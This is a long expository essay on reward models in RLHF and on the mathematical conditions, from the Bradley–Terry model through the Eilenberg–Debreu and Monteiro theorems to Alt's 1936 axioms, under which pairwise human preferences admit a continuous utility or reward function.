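# When pairwise human preferences can be represented by a continuous reward function

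## What a reward model assumes about human preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people like more. Chatbot developers train the reward model on human judgements, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators usually pick one of two responses instead of scoring each, so training has to turn many such picks into a number for each response.

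In economics, a utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for better options. Since the 1930s, economists and a few mathematicians have worked out when a person's preferences can be represented by a utility function, when that function can be continuous, and how much freedom remains in choosing it. A reward function, which assigns a real number to each response to a prompt, is the same mathematical object, so these theorems apply directly. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, traces the quantitative study of decisions back to the Port Royal Logic of 1662 and describes preference modelling today as compressing "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". Whether such a function can represent preferences depends on what the number is used for.

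### One comparison, followed through training

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course built on the same textbook. The prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the training set gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

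Some annotators can enter more than a binary choice. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale, from early work on Anthropic's Claude, that requires annotators to favor one response. Almost every developer then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the degree of preference.

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response and r(x,y) for the score. In the usual design a language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, the embedding, and one added linear layer turns that vector into the score. Suppose the untrained network happens to give A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. To compare these scores with a human choice, the developer needs a rule that converts them into a choice probability, the probability that a judge picks A over B. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry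 model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x,A)) leaves an expression in which only the difference between the scores appears:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, used here as the link function, the increasing function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. One justification for this curve comes from discrete choice theory. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, suppose that the judge perceives each reward with a random error added. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but slightly lopsided, the logistic formula follows exactly.

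With scores of 0.2 for A and 0.7 for the alternative, the gap is −0.5, so the network gives the annotator's choice of A a probability of 38%. The training loss for one record is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.97. A training step changes the network's weights to increase the gap, by an amount that depends on how improbable the choice was. After many steps the scores might be 1.4 and 0.4, which makes the gap 1 and the probability of choosing A about 73%.

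| Reward gap, A minus B | Probability of choosing A | Loss if the annotator chose A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so one comparison cannot determine a finite gap. A finite gap emerges when annotators disagree about the same pair. If 73 of 100 prefer A and 27 prefer B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by almost exactly 1. But real datasets typically contain only one verdict per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The preference frequency implied by a trained gap is therefore mostly an extrapolation from verdicts on other,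 similar pairs.

Because the formula uses only the gap between the scores, adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged, so 11.4 and 10.4 still give 73%. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response about the sky and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to a request for a poem would not change any probability in the training set. Pairwise data of this kind therefore cannot show whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. *ResponseRank (2025)* adds that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

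This freedom to choose each prompt's offset is harmless when the developer only picks the best response to each prompt, but it matters when the developer selects among responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored a pool of responses to many prompts with six reward models and kept the top 30%. They then subtracted from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The ranking within every prompt stayed the same, but the average human helpfulness rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop also appeared in the three models whose training used pairwise preferences. Although the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on the offsets, these models' raw offsets evidently carried some information about quality, presumably because all prompts share the same network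 weights.

### The preference relation behind the labels

Each label gives partial information about the judge's preference relation, which specifies, for every pair of alternatives A and B, whether the judge considers A at least as good as B, written A ≽ B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the judge strictly prefers A. If both hold, the judge is indifferent.

A preference relation is complete if at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for every pair. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. If a reward function r ranks responses as the judge does, the judge's preferences must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of real numbers is. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. A preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

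Completeness allows indifference but rules out incomparability, and in practice the two are easy to confuse. Lambert's lecture on preference data shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. One reader may find them equally good. Another may find that one has better rhymes and the other a better idea, and have no view on how to weigh rhymes against ideas. The first reader is indifferent, while the second reader's preference relation is incomplete, but both might press a "tie" button if given one.

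Training data often omit even indifference. A record with one chosen and one rejected response cannot represent a tie, and Zeng and colleagues also rule out ties between distinct responses by stating completeness for strict preference. Yet ties are common. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 57,477 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two language models. Of these contests, 31% ended in a tie, and the main analysis excluded them.

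For a finite list of responses, completeness and transitivity are also enough. If each response's score is the number of responses on the list that it is at least as good as, the scores rank the list exactly as the judge does. This count stops working when the alternatives form a continuum, such as the vectors a network can process.

### The topological terms

The theorems for infinite sets borrow their conditions from topology, the study of spaces in terms of which points lie close to which others.

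A set is closed if it contains every point to which its members come arbitrarily close. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a closed set. Without 1, the set would not be closed, because it would contain 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but not the number they approach. A set is open if the points outside it form a closed set.

A preference relation is continuous if, for each alternative, the set of alternatives at least as good and the set of alternatives at most as good are both closed. For someone who wants to sit as near as possible to a fountain in a park, the spots at least as good as a given bench form a disc around the fountain, including its edge. The spots at most as good are that edge and the rest of the park outside it. Both sets are closed, so the preference is continuous. An inspector who accepts every part shorter than 1 metre, rejects all others, and cares about nothing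 else does not have a continuous preference. The lengths at least as good as half a metre run up to 1 metre without including it, so that set is not closed. Parts of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 metres all pass, but the length they approach fails.

A space is connected if it cannot be split into two disjoint non-empty closed sets. A disc is connected, but a pair of discs with a gap between them is not. A space is path-connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points. This is a stronger condition, which a disc also meets. The standard example of a space that is connected but not path-connected is the graph of sin(1/x) for positive x, together with the origin. The curve oscillates faster as x shrinks and comes arbitrarily close to the origin, so the space is connected. But a path along the curve towards the origin would have to keep swinging between −1 and 1, so it could not converge to the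 origin.

The remaining two terms limit the size of a space. A space is separable if some countable set of its points, meaning a set that can be listed, comes arbitrarily close to every point. The ordinary plane is separable because the points whose coordinates are both fractions form such a set. The plane is no longer separable if we measure distance by rail and the only tracks are straight lines through one central station, with a line in every direction. A town 1 km from the station is then at least 1 km from every point on every other line, so the set would need a separate point on each line, and there are too many lines to list.

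A space is second-countable if every open set is a union of sets from a single countable family. In the plane, the discs with rational radii and rational centre coordinates form such a family. Every second-countable space is separable, and the two conditions are equivalent when a distance defines closeness. But the number line is separable and not second-countable if its basic open sets are the intervals that include their left end and exclude their right end. It is separable because every such interval contains a rational number. To see that it is not second-countable, consider the open set from *a* up to *a* + 1, whose smallest member is *a*. To form this set as a union, the family must contain a set whose smallest member is *a*. This holds for every real number *a*, and each needs a different set, so the family must be uncountable.

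Embeddings are vectors of a fixed length, and the space of all such vectors is connected and second-countable. However, the set of vectors that actual texts produce may not be connected. Some theorems on continuous utility functions rely on connectedness, while Gerard Debreu's 1954 theorem assumes second-countability instead.

### Ranking, gaps and averages

Developers use the reward in ways that demand different things of it, and a relation can meet one demand without meeting the others.

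Ranking is the least demanding use of a reward model. A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only an ordinal representation, a function that ranks the alternatives exactly as the preference relation does. The size of the gaps between scores has no meaning, so scores of 3, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C work as well as 3, 1 and 0, or 900, 5 and 4.

Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C give the same ranking as 3, 1 and 0, but the two sets are no longer interchangeable once the gaps between scores matter. The step from C to B is twice the step from B to A in the first set and half of it in the second. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that a judge picks A over B is 73% with the first set and 88% with the second. A function whose gaps also rank strengths of preference is called a difference representation, and only its zero point and unit can be chosen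 freely.

Strength of preference is different from frequency of choice, although RLHF usually infers strength from frequency. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone picks a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with it, and nearly everyone picks accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the frequencies match, Bradley–Terry gives both improvements the same reward gap, even though the medical improvement matters far more. To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, on more than 25,000 pairs. On pairs held out from training, rewards learned from the payment data predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices alone. That comparison favours the payment data, since accuracy was measured against payments, but it suggests that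 choices alone leave out much of what people report about strength of preference.

The third use is averaging. A chatbot produces its responses at random from a distribution, and reinforcement learning adjusts that distribution to raise the average reward, so the average has to rank uncertain outcomes. Compare a chatbot that always gives B with one that tosses a coin to choose between A and C. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, the coin toss averages 1.5, which is less than B's 2. If they score 3, 1 and 0, it still averages 1.5, which is now more than B's 1. Both sets of scores rank A above B and B above C, but they favour different chatbots. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an average ranks such options correctly. Lambert says that RLHF relies on their theorem to justify a scalar reward, and that essentially none of its conditions hold there. That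 may be too sweeping. Of the objections in the lecture, only intransitivity directly contradicts a condition of the theorem. Two others, that preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing, are reasons to doubt that there is one stable preference relation at all. A simpler problem is that annotators compare finished responses, never coin tosses between responses, so standard preference data contain no direct evidence of how people rank uncertain outcomes.

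In each case, a continuous reward function requires a further assumption. A score of 1 below a metre and 0 from there up represents the preferences of the inspector who rejects parts of 1 metre or more. No continuous function can represent them, because it would have to stay constant right up to 1 metre and then be lower at 1 metre itself. When gaps matter, a continuous reward also requires that a slight change to a response only slightly changes its gap to any other response, so the strengths or frequencies behind the gaps must vary smoothly too. For averages, von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition applies to probabilities rather than responses. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A judge can satisfy this condition and still value two almost identical responses very differently, so continuity in the response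 needs a separate assumption. The usual reward model has this assumption built in, since a linear layer is a continuous function of the embedding.

### Training returns a score in every case

Training can run and produce a reward function even if none of these conditions holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and those that the scores imply, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. If some reward function reproduces the true probabilities exactly, and the network can express it, the minimum recovers those probabilities. If none does, training returns the closest fit, which looks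 the same as an exact one.

When Bradley–Terry scores cannot match the preferences exactly, the closest fit can even rank the options in the wrong order. In an example that Xing constructs, A is better than B and B is better than C, but the faults of B and C are hard to spot next to A. In one version of the example, about 60% of judges pick A over B, 60% pick A over C, and 88% pick B over C. Every majority is correct and the majorities are transitive, so an ordinal representation exists. But Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce these percentages. Matching the first and third requires a gap of about 0.4 between A and B and about 2 between B and C. The gap between A and C would then be 2.4, which implies that 92% of judges pick A over C, not 60%. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The fitted reward therefore ranks B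 first, although A wins a majority against each of the others.

It is less clear how often this happens with real data. Xing took 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models and tested whether the win rates could have come from a single score for each model. The test rejected that hypothesis at the 1% level, but the votes pool many users and prompts, which can produce such a pattern even if every judge is consistent. The misfit was also small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and counting ties as half wins raised the p-value to 0.06. An average misfit of that size leaves most of the ranking intact, but models that are nearly equal could still be in the wrong order.

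## Ranking alternatives by a continuous function: the theorems of Eilenberg, Debreu and Monteiro

Picking the best of ten responses requires only an ordinal representation, which exists for any finite list if preferences are complete and transitive. These two conditions are not enough in an embedding space, which contains a continuum of points. From Vilfredo Pareto's time, economists drew indifference curves and assumed that a utility function lay behind them, until Herman Wold asked in 1943 under what conditions a continuous one exists. The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had already published a more general answer in a 1941 paper on topology. Uyanik and Khan (2021) point out in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that Tjalling Koopmans still left this paper out of his influential 1957 essays on economic theory.

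### What the theorems guarantee

Eilenberg's answer and the one that Gerard Debreu added in 1954 share a starting point and a conclusion. Let X be the space of alternatives, and let ≽ be a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation on it. Then there is a continuous function u from X to the real numbers such that, for all A and B in X,

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

The Eilenberg–Debreu theorem (1941, 1954) guarantees that every complete, transitive and continuous preference on a space X can be represented by a continuous real-valued function if X is connected and separable. Debreu's second-countable theorem (1954, with the proof completed in 1964) gives the same result if X is second-countable, whether or not X is connected. Each theorem covers spaces that the other does not. Two discs with a gap between them form a space that is second-countable but not connected. The space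 of all functions from the real line to the interval from 0 to 1, with closeness defined by comparing functions at finitely many inputs at a time, is connected and separable but not second-countable.

Eilenberg assumed that no two distinct alternatives tie. Debreu removed this restriction by treating each set of tied alternatives as a single object and applying Eilenberg's result to those objects. Uyanik and Khan regard this step as straightforward and consider Debreu's real contribution to be the second-countable theorem and its proof. For reward models, though, the step is essential, because a continuous preference on a plane must contain ties. If it had none, we could remove a point that has some points better than it and some worse, and the rest of the plane would split into two disjoint open sets, the better points and the worse points. This is impossible because a plane with one point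 missing is still connected. The same argument works in higher dimensions, so Eilenberg's original version covers no continuous preference over the whole space of embeddings with two or more coordinates.

Wakker (1988), in *Continuity of Preference Relations for Separable Topologies*, notes that separability alone does not guarantee a utility function. A ranking from Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, is a counterexample. It ranks real numbers by their distance from zero, with larger distances better, and breaks the tie between −x and x in favour of x for every positive x. A utility function u would therefore need u(−x) < u(x) for every positive x, and the intervals between these pairs of values would not overlap. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more positive real numbers than rational numbers, so no utility function exists, continuous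 or otherwise.

This ranking is not continuous in the usual topology on the number line, but it becomes continuous if the basic open sets are the intervals that include their left end and exclude their right end. For positive x, the numbers worse than x form the interval [−x, x), which is a basic open set. With this topology, the number line is separable but neither connected nor second-countable.

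### From a countable list to every alternative

The proof of both theorems first builds a function that ranks correctly, and only then makes it continuous.

The construction starts with a countable set, where the simple count that ranks a finite list can be infinite but a weighted count works. If the alternatives v₁, v₂, v₃, … have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the score of each is the total weight of the alternatives that are at most as good as it. No score exceeds 1. A better alternative's total includes everything in a worse one's total plus its own weight, so the scores rank the alternatives correctly. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gets the same result by taking the alternatives one at a time and giving each a number that fits its rank among those already numbered. Neither method can number a continuum directly, since no list includes all its points.

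The next step is to use the conditions on the space to find a countable family V of alternatives that separates all strict preferences. This means that whenever x is strictly better than y, written x ≻ y, some v in V satisfies x ≽ v ≽ y. Fishburn and Wakker both prove that a complete and transitive preference has a utility function, continuous or not, exactly when such a family exists.

Suppose the space is connected and separable, and take any x ≻ y. The alternatives worse than x form an open set, and so do the alternatives better than y. Together they include everything, because any alternative not better than y is at most as good as y and so worse than x. A connected space is not the union of two disjoint non-empty open sets, so these two must overlap. Their overlap, the alternatives strictly between x and y, is open. It therefore contains a member of the countable set that comes arbitrarily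 close to every point, so that set can serve as V.

Dean gives a more concrete argument for convex subsets of n-dimensional space, meaning sets that contain the whole segment between any two of their points. Suppose x ≻ y and nothing lies strictly between them in the ranking. The midpoint of the segment from x to y is then either at least as good as x or at most as good as y. We replace x with the midpoint in the first case and y in the second. Repeating this halves the segment each time, so its two ends converge to the same point. By continuity, that point is at least as good as the original x and at most as good as the original y. Transitivity then gives y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

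In a second-countable space, we build V by first choosing one alternative from each non-empty basic open set. If x ≻ y and something lies strictly between them, the alternatives there form a non-empty open set, which contains a basic set and so a chosen alternative. If nothing lies strictly between them, the pair is a jump, and y is a best member of the open set of alternatives worse than x. Some basic set contains y and lies inside this open set, so y is a best member of that basic set too. The best members of a set all tie with each other, so different jumps need different basic sets. There are only countably many basic sets, so there are only countably many jumps, and we complete V by adding the lower end of each jump.

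With V in hand, the weighted count extends to every alternative in the space:

u(x) = total weight of the v with x ≽ v, plus total weight of the v with x ≻ v.

Suppose x ≻ y, and let v be a member of V that separates them. Every weight that counts towards u(y) also counts towards u(x). If v is better than y, its weight enters the first total for x but not for y. If v ties with y, the same is true of the second total. In both cases u(x) > u(y). Alternatives that tie get equal scores.

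This u ranks the alternatives correctly, but it can be discontinuous. Let the alternatives be the numbers from 0 to 1, with larger ones better, and let V be the rational numbers among them. If a rational number between 0 and 1 has weight 1/8, then u is more than 1/8 lower at every smaller number and more than 1/8 higher at every larger number, however close. The function jumps at every rational number, even though the preference is continuous.

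### Closing the gaps

Fishburn gives a simpler function with an unnecessary jump. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 2, with larger ones better. The function is f(x) = x for x ≤ 1 and f(x) = x + 1 for x > 1. It ranks the alternatives correctly, but its values skip every number above 1 up to and including 2. Subtracting 1 from every value above 2 removes the jump and keeps the ranking.

| Alternative | Value of f | Value after closing the gap |
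|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

Some gaps in a function's values cannot be removed. If the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, endpoints included, the function u(x) = x leaves a gap between 1 and 2. This gap is harmless because the alternatives on either side of it are also separated. The function takes both end values of this gap, 1 and 2, whereas in the needless case it takes the value 1 but not the value 2.

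Debreu's gap lemma uses this difference to give a general way of repairing utility functions. Estevan (2020) states the lemma exactly in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*. A gap of a set S of real numbers is an interval of positive length that contains no member of S, has members of S on both sides, and cannot be made any longer. For every S there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap of g(S) is open, meaning that it excludes its endpoints, which must then belong to g(S). We can therefore repair a utility function u by taking S to be its set of values and replacing u(x) with g(u(x)).

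Once all gaps are open, continuity of the preference makes the function continuous. A function is continuous if, for every number a, the alternatives that score below a form an open set and those that score above a do too. Fishburn, who follows Debreu's 1964 paper here, checks the possible positions of a:

- If a is the score of some alternative y, the alternatives below a are those worse than y, and they form an open set because the preference is continuous.
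- If a lies in a gap, the upper end of the gap is the score of some alternative z, and the alternatives below a are those worse than z.
- If a is neither a score nor in a gap, then either no scores lie below a, or all of them do, or scores come arbitrarily close to a from below. In the last case the alternatives below a are a union of sets of the form "worse than y", and a union of open sets is open.

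The argument for scores above a is symmetric. For Fishburn's f, the argument for scores below a fails at a = 1.5, because no alternative has the score at the upper end of the gap. The alternatives that score below 1.5 are the numbers from 0 to 1, including 1, and they do not form an open set within the numbers from 0 to 2.

Sliding the values together, as in the table, does not always work when there are infinitely many gaps. Estevan describes sets of values whose gaps are all half-open and have a total length equal to that of the whole interval. Closing all these gaps by sliding would squeeze every value into a single point. Debreu used the lemma in 1954, but the original proof was incomplete, and he corrected it in 1964.

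Later proofs are much shorter. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) builds on the textbook construction for countable ordered sets, and Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, uses only the order of the real numbers. In a similar proof, we call two members of S neighbours if no member of S lies between them. There are only countably many pairs of neighbours, since each pair encloses a different rational number. Adding all the rational numbers between each pair gives an enlarged set with no neighbours. We then choose a countable subset of it that includes all the added numbers and has a member strictly between any two members of the enlarged set.

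By a theorem of Georg Cantor, any countable ordering without neighbours and without a first or last member can be matched one for one, in the same order, with the rational numbers between 0 and 1. We give each chosen number its matching rational, and every other member of the enlarged set the least upper bound of the rationals given to the chosen numbers below it. (A first member gets 0 and a last member gets 1.) Every rational between 0 and 1 is now in use. We then remove the added numbers. Any gap this leaves contains a rational, which must have belonged to an added number. The gap therefore lies between two former neighbours, whose new values are its ends, so it is open.

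Herden and Mehta (1996) show in *Open gaps, metrization and utility* that the lemma and the representation theorem can each be used to prove the other.

### The converse, and the freedom that remains

If a continuous function u represents a preference, the preference must be complete, transitive and continuous. Completeness and transitivity follow from the order of the real numbers. To prove continuity, Dean supposes that alternatives xₙ converge to x and alternatives yₙ converge to y, with xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n, but that y ≻ x. Then u(y) is greater than u(x), and δ can be defined as half the difference. Because u is continuous, u(xₙ) < u(x) + δ and u(yₙ) > u(y) − δ for large enough n. The two bounds are equal, so u(xₙ) < u(yₙ), which contradicts xₙ ≽ yₙ.

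A preference can have a continuous utility function even if the space is not connected, separable or second-countable. For example, a constant function represents a judge who is indifferent between all alternatives, whatever the space. The theorems assume these conditions to guarantee a continuous utility function for every continuous preference. Fishburn also proves, with no condition on the space, that a preference that has a utility function has a continuous one if and only if the preference is continuous. A jump in a utility function is therefore not evidence that the preference is discontinuous.

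If u represents a preference, so does any strictly increasing function of u. The scores r, r³ and σ(r) all rank responses identically, so a developer who needs only the ranking can map any reward into the range from 0 to 1. All representations of the same preference are related in this way. If u and w both represent it, matching each value u(x) with w(x) gives a strictly increasing function from the values of u to the values of w. If the space is connected and both u and w are continuous, this matching function is also continuous, because both sets of values are intervals and an increasing function from one interval onto another cannot jump.

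The gap lemma relies on g being free to stretch and shrink distances between utilities. Estevan studies a judge who notices a difference only when two utilities are more than 1 apart, so g must preserve that threshold. A function that does this and also makes all gaps open may not exist. Estevan proves a version of the lemma for such judges under extra conditions, including that there is no infinite chain of noticeable improvements. The ordinal theorem can also be a first step when differences between scores carry more meaning than this. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) uses the Eilenberg–Debreu function as a step towards a difference representation.

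### Countable bounds in place of separability

Some spaces that economists use are not separable. One is the space of all bounded infinite sequences of numbers, where the distance between two sequences is the largest difference between matching entries (strictly, the least upper bound of those differences). There are uncountably many sequences of zeros and ones, and any two of them are at distance 1, so no countable set contains points arbitrarily close to all of them. Monteiro's *Some results on the existence of utility functions on path connected spaces* (1987) shows that path-connectedness can take the place of separability.

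A preference is countably bounded if there is a countable set F of alternatives such that every alternative x satisfies f ≽ x ≽ f′ for some f and f′ in F. Monteiro proved that a continuous preference on a path-connected space has a continuous utility function exactly when it is countably bounded. Having a best and a worst alternative is therefore enough, since F can consist of those two.

Paths help because they are continuous images of an interval and therefore separable. Suppose first that there is a best alternative and a worst one, and join them by a path. Take any alternative x. The points on the path that are at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do those that are at most as good. Neither set is empty, and together they cover the path. Since the path is connected, the sets share a point, which ties with x. Every alternative therefore ties with some point on this path. The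 Eilenberg–Debreu theorem gives a continuous utility on the path, and we can give x the value of the point it ties with. These values fill an interval, so the extended function is continuous by Fishburn's argument.

If there are countably many bounds, we can join one of them to each of the others by a path. The union of these countably many paths is still connected and separable, and every alternative ties with a point on it. The condition is also necessary, because if u represents the preference, some countable set of alternatives has values that approach the upper and lower limits of u, or reach them where a best or worst alternative exists. This set bounds the preference.

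Connectedness without path-connectedness would not be enough. For example, the points of a square can be ranked lexicographically, by the first coordinate and then by the second, and this ranking can also define which points are close. The space is then connected and has a best and a worst point, but no utility function represents the ranking.

Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, derive a further result for compact spaces, which in ordinary n-dimensional space are the closed and bounded sets. A continuous preference on a compact space always has a best and a worst point. If the space is also path-connected, every continuous preference on it has a utility function, even if the space is not separable.

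### The long line and other non-separable spaces

Monteiro's condition can fail, and the standard example is the long line. It consists of uncountably many unit intervals laid end to end, whereas an ordinary half-line has only countably many. The construction starts with the countable ordinals, an uncountable ordered set in which every non-empty subset has a first member and every member has only countably many before it. A copy of the open interval from 0 to 1 is then inserted between each ordinal and the next. The order of the points defines closeness, and points further along are better.

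Arias de Reyna and colleagues prove that the stretch of the long line from its start to any later point has exactly the structure of the interval from 0 to 1. The long line is therefore path-connected, and the preference has a continuous utility on each such stretch. No utility represents the preference on the whole line. For continuous utilities, this follows because no countable set bounds the preference. Each point in a countable set has only countably many places ahead of it in the queue, and a countable union of countable sets is countable, so some place lies beyond every point in the set. A direct argument also rules out discontinuous utilities. Each place and the next would need their own interval on the number line, and each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many places and only countably many rationals.

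Arias de Reyna and colleagues use the long line to show that every non-separable metric space (a metric space is one where a distance defines closeness) has a continuous preference with no utility function. The plane with distances by rail, where every journey between lines passes through the central station, shows how the construction works. There is one town exactly 1 km from the station in each direction, so there are uncountably many such towns, and any two are 2 km apart. The construction assigns a different town to each place in the queue and marks the stretch of track within half a kilometre of each of these towns. The stretches do not overlap.

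We now assign each point of the plane a position on the long line and rank points by their positions. Points outside the marked stretches all get the starting position. Along each stretch, the position rises continuously from the starting position at the edge to the town's place in the queue at the town. This is possible because the part of the long line below any position is a copy of an ordinary interval. The ranking is continuous, but no countable set of points bounds it, because the towns reach arbitrarily far along the long line. The same construction works in any non-separable metric space, because such a space contains uncountably many points that keep some minimum distance from one another.

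Herden and Pallack (2000), in *Useful topologies and separable systems*, call a topology useful if every continuous preference has a continuous utility. The topology of a metric space is useful exactly when it is second-countable, which for metric spaces is the same as being separable. In a non-separable metric space, many continuous preferences still have continuous utilities, but some do not. Monteiro constructs a convex preference without one on an infinite-dimensional space. Convexity, a standard regularity condition in economics, means that if two alternatives are both at least as good as a third, so is every mixture of the two.

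### Why finite-dimensional embeddings escape

Embeddings have finitely many coordinates, so the space of all such vectors is second-countable, even if there are several thousand coordinates. Wakker notes that every subset of a second-countable space is also second-countable. Debreu's second-countable theorem therefore applies to the set of vectors that actual texts produce, even if that set consists of many separate pieces. If a judge's preference depends on the text only through its embedding, and is complete, transitive and continuous on that set, a continuous reward function represents it.

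A space with infinitely many coordinates can still be separable. The sequences whose squared terms have a finite sum form a separable space under the usual distance, but the bounded sequences under the largest-difference distance do not, though no reward model computes with either space.

A more practical limitation is that the theorems guarantee some continuous function of the embedding, whereas the usual reward model applies a linear one. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and a judge prefers points closer to a fixed centre. The negative of the distance to the centre is a continuous utility. No linear function represents this preference, because the points that tie for the judge form circles, while those that tie under a non-constant linear function form straight lines. To represent it with a linear last layer, the earlier layers would have to produce a different embedding, in which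 responses that tie for the judge lie on the same straight line, or on the same flat surface in higher dimensions.

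## Strength of preference: Alt's 1936 conditions and their modern form

The utility functions of Eilenberg and Debreu only rank alternatives. A judge has to provide more than a ranking for the gaps between their values to have meaning. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange assumed that people can also judge whether moving from x to y brings a greater gain than moving from z to u. Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (2012) traces the discussion of such comparisons back to Pareto and dates its most heated phase to 1934–38.

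Lange proved that the two kinds of comparison leave at most one differentiable utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and sketched an argument that one exists. E. H. Phelps Brown objected that the sketch tacitly assumed the comparisons had properties that numbers have but judgements may lack, and concluded that no assumption about a consumer's experience could make utility measurable. Harro Bernardelli thought we cannot measure satisfaction itself but can assign numbers to it uniquely. Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* ("On the Measurability of Utility"), accepted Phelps Brown's objection but not the conclusion, and set out to list the missing properties and prove that they suffice. Alt replied to Bernardelli that, from another standpoint, every measurement in science or daily life only assigns numbers in this way.

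### The seven conditions

Alt's alternatives are bundles of n goods. Every good is divisible at will, so a bundle is a list of n non-negative numbers. The change from bundle x to bundle y is written x → y. The symbols ≻, ∼ and ≺ compare both bundles (better, equally good, worse) and changes (greater, equal or smaller gain). A change for the worse counts as a negative gain.

1. Comparison of bundles: for any x and y, exactly one of x ≻ y, x ∼ y and x ≺ y holds.
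2. Comparison of changes: for any x, y, z and u, exactly one of (x → y) ≻ (z → u), (x → y) ∼ (z → u) and (x → y) ≺ (z → u) holds.
3. Order: for bundles and for changes, ≻ and ≺ are transitive, never hold in both directions at once, and never hold between a thing and itself. The relation ∼ is transitive and symmetric, and everything stands in it to itself.
4. Agreement: x ≻ y holds exactly when (z → x) ≻ (z → y), and exactly when (x → z) ≺ (y → z). A better destination means a greater gain, and a better starting point means a smaller one.
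5. Adding up: if (x → y) ≻ (x′ → y′) and (y → z) ≽ (y′ → z′), then (x → z) ≻ (x′ → z′). The same holds for smaller gains and for equal ones.
6. Continuity: let bundles y₁, y₂, … converge to y, so that the quantity of each good converges. If yᵢ ≽ z for every i, then y ≽ z. If (yᵢ → z) ≽ (z → u) for every i, then (y → z) ≽ (z → u). If (x → yᵢ) ≽ (yᵢ → z) for every i, then (x → y) ≽ (y → z). The same holds with ≼.
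7. Equally spaced chains: if x ≺ y ≺ z, there is a finite chain x₁, x₂, …, xₖ that starts with x₁ ∼ x and x₂ ∼ y, in which every step is an equal gain, and which comes so close to z that (xₖ → z) ≺ (x → y). A matching condition covers chains that run downwards.

Condition 7 is the counterpart of the Archimedean axiom for numbers, under which any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. It rules out a gain so large that no number of smaller equal gains could add up to it. Alt takes it to mean, in essence, that any two goods are commensurable.

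### Four bundles

Suppose bundle A is empty, B contains a biscuit, C contains a cup of tea, and D contains both. Someone ranks them D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. The table shows the gain from each upward change under three sets of scores that all represent this ranking.

| Change | Scores 0, 1, 3, 7 | Scores 0, 1, 3, 10 | Scores 0, 3, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B → C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A → C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
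| C → D | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| B → D | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| A → D | 7 | 10 | 7 |

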